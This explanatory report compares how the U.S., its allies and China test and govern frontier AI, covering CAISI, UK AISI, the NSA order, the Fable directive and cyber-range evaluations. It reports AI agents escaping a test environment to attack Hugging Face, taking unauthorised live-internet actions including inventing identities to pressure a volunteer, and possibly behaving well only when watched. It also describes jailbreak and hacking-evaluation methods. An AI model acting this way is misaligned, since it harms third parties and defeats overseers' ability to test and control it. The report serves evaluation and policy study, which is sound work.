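# How U.S. AI testing, standards and law compare with those of allies and adversaries

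## What it takes to demonstrate that an AI system is safe

Governments have long required the makers of cars, aircraft and medicines to show that their products are safe enough for the public. Since 2023, a growing number have asked something similar of companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems that are among the most capable of their time. The U.S. federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with companies, the European Union has written duties into law, and China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. Each arrangement includes people who run tests, tools for running them, standards for judging the results, and law that attaches consequences to those results.

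The main American partners in this comparison are the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the main rivals are China and Russia. "Ally" and "adversary" are Washington's labels for political relationships and don't indicate how well anyone tests AI. In his June 2026 order on AI security, President Trump undertook to protect American inventions from "theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body inside the U.S. standards agency NIST, is responsible for evaluating both "U.S. and adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page titled with the body's newest name. The labels are imprecise. Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and CAISI must also guard American technology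 against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a duty that concerns the European Union at least as much as China.

### How a carmaker's claim becomes believable

In a frontal crash, a driver's head may hit the wheel or snap forward hard enough to injure the brain. American regulators have turned this hazard into a numerical limit. In a collision with a rigid wall at up to 35 miles per hour, the head injury criterion, which engineers compute from the deceleration of a dummy's head, may not exceed 700. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also runs its own crash tests, analyses the data and shares them with the public, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes, so a buyer or a rival manufacturer can see the same figures as the regulator.

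Someone must then decide whether the product can be sold. In the European Union, a national authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States, the maker certifies its own cars and can sell them without official approval, but the regulator tests a sample afterwards and can order a recall. In both systems, someone other than the maker has the power to stop a car's sale.

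The figure of 700 is meaningful only because decades of injury research connect readings on a dummy to injuries in people. Without that research, the test would still produce a number, but nobody would know what injury to expect from it. Much of the difficulty with AI is in establishing a similar connection between test results and real-world harm.

### Tests, standards, laws and the checks between them

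Debates about AI often treat six different things as one. The car helps to separate them.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of a car |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A procedure that yields a measurement or an observation; for AI, usually an "evaluation" | The crash into the wall |
| Technical standard | An agreed written specification of how to measure something, or of what counts as good enough | The design of the dummy and the placing of its sensors |
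| Law | A rule that a state can enforce | The ban on selling cars that exceed the limit |
| Conformity assessment | A check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets stated requirements | The American maker's self-certification; the European authority's approval |
| Audit | An examination of an organisation's records and practices against set criteria | An inspection of whether the factory still builds the car as approved |
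| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use | A developer's argument that its driverless car is fit for the streets of one city |

The terminology is misleading. America's "Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards" are binding regulations, whereas most of what engineers call standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them. A company with a dangerous product can pass an audit if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures. A conformity assessment is only as good as the requirements behind it, because a product can meet all of them and still hurt people in a way their drafters did not foresee.

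A safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence is enough to show that a system is safe, including what would happen if an assumption turned out to be false. Britain began requiring safety cases from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The method suits novel systems that don't yet have a good checklist. Its weakness is that the person who writes the argument usually wants it to succeed, and military buyers have seen safety cases become mere paperwork. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer with the expertise and authority to reject it.

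### Why general-purpose AI is harder

A car has one main use, but people ask a frontier model to draft contracts, explain chemistry and operate software, and its developer cannot list their requests in advance. Even identifying the hazard is hard, as shown by DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) from the company Scale AI and CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose its 600 chemistry questions because their purpose is ambiguous, since the same procedure may lead to a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 percent. They also usually answered questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the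 benefit fell, but they could not find this pattern.

It is hard to say whether that is a failure. A student and a poisoner can ask the same question, and chemistry has no agreed counterpart to the figure of 700 for how much help is too much.

Current tests also often fail to predict how an AI system will perform in the real world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, attributes this finding to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared. One reason for the failure is inflated scores. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, which may include a widely circulated test, and a model can then reproduce the answers without having the skill being tested. Max Fenkell of Scale said this is why governments need their own tests, with questions that no model has been trained on.

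Developers update an AI model after release, connect it to new tools and let other companies build on it, whereas a car leaves the factory much as the regulator approved it. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warn that small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. An evaluation of one version may therefore not hold for the next. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the version in use may be one its developer has never seen.

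A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem regulators have already faced with cars. Until 2015, the software in many Volkswagen diesels recognised official emissions tests and fully cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model can acquire similar behaviour from ordinary training, because it learns to distinguish kinds of text and test prompts often look unlike real users' requests. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to examine how models behave in actual use, but developers hold most records of that use.

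Even an honest test with no failures can rule out only failure rates above a certain level. Suppose a tester draws 600 requests at random from real use, and the model handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n. The 600 trials therefore exclude, with 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 0.5 percent, and a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 500,000 times daily. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Attackers can cause failures more often than these limits suggest, because they search for requests that make the model fail instead of drawing them at random.

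Independent checks on AI safety are weak too. Some government testing does exist. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos and within a week published a warning that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (September 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose. But UK AISI cannot impose a decision on a company, and Kore and Dhawan add that bodies of this kind do not certify any system as safe. They contribute findings, and somebody else, usually the developer, decides what to do about them.

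Publishing the questions in an AI test can ruin it, whereas publishing a crash-test protocol does little harm because the surest way to pass is to build a stronger car. UK AISI therefore keeps some details of its methods confidential, which protects its tests but makes them harder for outsiders to check. A government could still publish its limits while keeping its questions secret. The US government had published neither by September 2026, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August.

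### Three claims a government may want shown

"Safe" covers at least three separate claims about a model, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

A developer may claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give a novice real help towards a chemical weapon. Testers call such help "uplift", meaning what a person can do with the model beyond what they could already do. They measure it with question sets like DualChem, or by comparing how people perform a task with and without the model. The developer's claim is hard to prove because a model that performs poorly may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked badly, given it too few tools or stopped too soon. Confidence in the claim therefore depends on how hard capable people tried to prove it false.

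If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to show instead that safeguards prevent its misuse, such as training the model to refuse, putting filters around it, and monitoring accounts. The usual test is red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and try to get harmful output. Failed attacks make the developer's claim more plausible but can't prove it, and one successful attack refutes it. According to CEPA, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. This is good evidence that outside testing improves a product, but much weaker evidence that no vulnerabilities remained. Red-teaming results count for little with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the parameters can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. The argument for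 releasing such a model has to rest mainly on its lack of dangerous capabilities.

The remaining claim is that a model behaves as its developer intends when nobody is trying to misuse it. When the UK government introduced the British institute's new remit in February 2025, it told Parliament that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). In 2026, according to CEPA's article, OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a closed test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a digital library popular with developers. Strong refusals would not have prevented this, because no user had made a forbidden request. To test for such behaviour, testers need long, realistic tasks in which a model acts with some freedom. A model's ability to recognise a test undermines these tests most, because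 a capable but badly behaved system might behave well while it is being observed.

Governments give some of the three claims more weight than others. CAISI's list of duties puts capabilities first, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also mentions "covert, malicious behavior", but in the item about adversaries' systems.

### Where the government testers came from

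In April 2023, Britain set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. According to Kore and Dhawan, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise early access to new models. In November 2023, around the time of the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within NIST. Japan followed early in 2024. Later that year, ten founding members, including the United States and all seven partners compared here, formed an international network of such institutes. China has since set up its own institute.

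Both of the original institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, while Kore and Dhawan call the move a fundamental pivot. Both views are partly right, because testing for the gravest dangers continued but the institute would not look for harms such as discrimination. On 3 June the American institute became CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national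 security and made the centre industry's main point of contact for testing.

The American body has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and by late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties are worded almost exactly as they were in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), and NIST's website still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the initials CAISI.

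## How governments get to examine models before release

No federal statute requires American developers to show the government their models before release, so CAISI gets models by agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the centre's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two gaps in the 2024 agreements, which did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out some frontier developers. The newer agreements narrowed only the second gap. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists their purposes as sharing information,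 encouraging voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities, but does not include informing the public.

Developers often give CAISI models with some or all of the safeguards removed, because testers learn little about what a model can do when it refuses, for example, to answer a question about malware. Officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. PYMNTS describes all of these as pre-deployment evaluations, but NIST's wording also covers assessments after release, so the government may have seen fewer than 40 models in advance.

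### The order of 2 June 2026

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, disagreed about who should test models. President Trump largely settled the dispute in favour of the security agencies with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave the work to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend military networks. These agencies are in charge but must consult Commerce.

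The agencies had 60 days to design a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early. The order puts the 30 days before release to these partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period instead as a window before public release.

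A developer can decline to hand over a model, but the NSA can label it without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the agency does so through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). In practice, the NSA needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model, so under the order alone, a company that refused to cooperate could release its model before the agency had labelled it.

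The threshold also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice towards a chemical weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. CAISI could still examine that model under its own agreements.

The order provides that nothing in "this section" authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. That is narrower than the explicit ban on mandatory licensing that Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* describes, because it leaves intact any powers officials hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

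### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a select group of users, while Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, was for general use. On 12 June the company received a directive requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either version in any country, including the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

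The directive followed a warning from Amazon that people could get around Fable's safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a group of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument. Commerce did not publish its reasons.

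The US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, together with UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. They spent thousands of hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a broad range of forbidden help. Anthropic said at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable. Both the government's testers and the company therefore knew roughly what the tests could establish, but there was no agreed limit for how serious a bypass must be before a model has to come off the market.

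The legal basis was unusual too. Commerce regularly sends private letters requiring exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to get a licence to supply particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two other new features. Commerce appeared to treat an AI model as a controlled technology in itself, and it treated remote use of the model as an export, contrary to advisory opinions it had issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to all foreigners worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department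 had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a set of trusted organisations from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were more than 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers had Fable back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique. Government testers at CAISI tested the old safeguards, which had prompted the directive, and the new ones. By Anthropic's account, they judged both extraordinarily strong.

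According to CyberScoop, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic promised to give federal testers more access to future models before release, with support from its technical staff. It also promised to develop a common scale of jailbreak severity with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the government agreed to use it, the scale could supply part of the limit that was missing in June.

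While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. OpenAI presented the delay as a response to a request, not an order, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models overnight. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Google said later in July that it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

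### A framework that few people have read

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that it was complete but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published it by 13 October.

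Outsiders know the contents of the U.S. rulebook only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, although officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it. That limit could reduce the risk from developers' internal use of models before release. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

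The framework leaves out open-weight models. The White House told developers this on the same day that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Examination before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall one after people have downloaded it. The exclusion also covers the Chinese developers that worry Washington most, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although they were unlikely to volunteer their models. It spares American open-weight developers a possible month's delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

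It is unclear when the programme began to operate. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but did not say whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One.

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

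CAISI's findings may also have become harder to see. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) cited that article in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing partly that its public assessments of DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

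If officials did give that instruction, it did not end all of CAISI's public work. The DualChem chemistry benchmark appeared after the centre's renaming in the autumn. But Scale AI published it, and a benchmark is not a government report on what testers found in a new American model. It is unclear whether CAISI can freely publish such reports.

### Promises with dates

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the industry on safety controls for frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump has called the accord "morally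 binding", in effect acknowledging that it has no legal force.

Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. At that meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

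The accord contained four commitments but set no dates for them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies accepted in early December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

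The auditors may therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and those standards will be internal to each company. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the listed commitments do not include publishing their findings. Hiring them still has some value, because an outsider may notice that a company ignores its own rules, and directors who have been told this cannot easily claim later that they didn't know. But an audit of a company's controls does not measure what its next model can do, so the accord cannot replace testing before release.

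### Access in Britain and other partner countries

UK AISI also needs developers' consent to examine their models. It can receive a model early enough for the developer to act on its findings before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

The institute can also test models with safeguards switched off. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and important safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs the models took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The institute published these results even though they reflected badly on both developers and on its own containment of the tests. There is no comparable public account of what CAISI found in American models that year.

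Even with such findings, UK AISI cannot delay or stop a release. It can warn the developer, other parts of government and the public, and a developer that values its reputation has reason to listen. American officials, by contrast, have shown they can take a model off the market. The June directive applied to foreigners everywhere, which on its face included British government testers, so Britain's access to an American model depends on the U.S. government as well as the developer.

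Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore established their institutes in 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025. The institutes were set up mainly to do research, develop testing methods and guidance, and work with foreign counterparts. None was founded with the legal power to demand an unreleased model or delay its launch. They have to negotiate for early access, mostly with foreign companies, and have less to offer in return than CAISI, which can bring in government specialists with classified knowledge.

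### Is it licensing?

In the Center for American Progress' article, Adam Conner argues that American measures together amount to a licensing system, though no single measure created one. In his view, the government now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who may have them early and when companies may release them. Some critics on the right agree. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

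Supporters describe the order in much milder terms. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) presents it as a way for the government to get an "early look" at certain models, and emphasises that it creates no mandatory licensing. Developers have no general duty to apply for permission and face no set penalty for launching without it.

The events of June and July fit the critics' description better. For 18 days Anthropic literally needed a licence. OpenAI held back its general release until officials were satisfied, and Lutnick used the word "approve". But two cases within a month, both involving models with unusual hacking ability, are weak evidence of a permanent system. The test would come if a company declined a government request and launched anyway. Anthropic came closest when its chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that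 Bove cites. If those requests preceded the directive, as seems likely, other developers have good reason to doubt that they can refuse.

The dispute is mostly about how the government should block a model, not whether it ever should. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic protested, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Both object to officials using this power without published criteria or a clear route of appeal. A formal licensing law would be burdensome, but it would at least specify what a company had to prove. Several bills in Congress attempt this in different ways, and the EU has already written its inspection powers into law.

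Cairncross said at a conference in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete 48 hours after it was completed. He wants a flexible structure in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly to problems. The speed of events partly supports him. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model in April because of its hacking skills, and within four months other developers had introduced models with similar skills. A threshold written into law that spring might have been out of date by autumn.

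Officials could keep the framework flexible without keeping it secret, however, since they can publish it and revise it a month later. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong, as it is for any test questions, and its contents could also show attackers which abilities the government fears most. The case is much weaker for the framework, which the order did not classify. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but gave no reason for refusing to publish.

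### The NSA as examiner and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, without outside review. The order is slightly less clear than this implies. Several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director must consult other officials before making "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold, labelling a particular model, or both. But those officials share the same classified evidence, so consulting them is a weak safeguard against error, and a developer has no stated way to challenge the result.

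The NSA is also a customer. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the agency has been experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives its staff a practical knowledge of hacking that few civilian testers could match. It also gives the agency an interest in getting early access to the models it labels most dangerous, and perhaps in keeping quiet about what they can do. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills in Congress, wants a civilian agency to handle oversight for this sort of reason, so that people outside the security services can question it.

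The federation's proposal would change less. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, would assess models, while cleared government agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds them, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose judgements they would review, than of the companies. The benchmark would still be classified, so the public would not see the centres' reasoning either. The benefit would be that a second group of specialists could tell the NSA, before it acted, that it had misjudged a model.

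## The tests and software that government evaluators use

Government testers must turn a broad worry about a model, such as that it might help hackers, into tasks they can run and score. Hacking suits this well because testers can build an imitation network and see whether a model can break in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the hardest such network the institute has built.

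### One hacking test from start to finish

Testers begin by choosing a threat to simulate. For Zero Energy, a simulated network, or cyber range, UK AISI imagined an attacker taking over the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weak route, so a model had to find its own way in.

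Ranges are expensive, so UK AISI also has a suite of narrow tasks. Each is a self-contained puzzle in which a model must, for example, take a program apart and exploit a flaw in it to reach a hidden string, or "flag". Narrow tasks are cheap to repeat and isolate one skill, but they are a poor test of whether a model can combine many skills over a day's work and recover when something goes wrong.

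The testers then try to bring out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. In Zero Energy, the models started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, with a connection to the network but no account on it. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them a goal but no hints about how to reach it. Testers also decide how much effort to allow, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

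Scoring is easiest when the outcome is beyond dispute. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the goal in the Zero Energy range was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's Windows systems, so a model succeeded only if it produced the right string. On an earlier range, The Last Ones, UK AISI also counted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed, which shows how far failed attempts got.

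Chance affects what a model writes, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore repeat the test and report how much the results could owe to luck. UK AISI published the following range results in 2026, the earlier ones in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Range | Defences | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
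| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Strong | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. With 95 percent confidence, a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has a true success rate between 7 and 65 percent, and one that succeeds in six of ten has a rate between 26 and 88 percent. The two models had also been close on the institute's hardest narrow tasks, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today.

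The Zero Energy results are much clearer. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with the same confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on that range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines reported five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. UK AISI also found that both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on any earlier range.

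A real company's network might be harder to take over. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. UK AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In other ways the network may have been harder to attack than most, because it had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems to exploit. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

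UK AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the top level in the company's safety framework. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted fuller access. UK AISI ran its test with safeguards off, so the result is strong evidence of a dangerous capability but doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Checking the safeguards requires other tests, such as those OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, in which it checked whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds still worked and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

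### Why failure proves less than success

GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but that doesn't prove it can't. The 3/n limit applies to a run of failed attacks as well as to a run of safe answers. A model that has failed all of 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With only 12 failures, the approximation is rougher, and the exact limit is about 22 percent.

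A 3 percent success rate offers little reassurance if an attacker can keep trying, because the model would succeed about once in 33 attempts. If each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successful intrusion would cost about $5,600. Failed attempts might alert the victim, but testers can't measure that on a range that nobody is monitoring.

The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the model as the testers did. A larger token budget or a better scaffold changes p, and earlier failures don't put an upper limit on the new value. UK AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for each narrow task. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when the institute removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. On the ranges, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with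 more.

Better tools can matter just as much. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a defended network without a harness (supporting software), and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. When Booz Allen gave a harness to the model it had ranked 15th, that model matched the leader, according to Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A government that had cleared the 15th model based on the original ranking would have badly underestimated its abilities. UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and calls even the successful results "a floor, not a ceiling".

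Evaluators still have a good reason to limit effort, because doing so lets them compare models over time. UK AISI uses its narrow tasks to estimate each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

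These estimates are less certain at the high end. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute timed people on just over a third of the suite, using experts' guesses for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, so the suite can no longer measure the limit of what the best models can do. The institute built Zero Energy partly to give models a harder test, but two of them solved it the first time it was used.

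### What each country's tools measure

UK AISI runs many of its tests in Inspect, a framework it released as open-source software in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that compares the outcome with the target. Inspect can confine the model's actions to an isolated computer. It also logs each run, so a second evaluator can check what the model did as well as its score. CAISI, under its earlier name, adapted for Inspect an existing test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

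The tools that governments and state-backed laboratories have built elsewhere often answer different questions.

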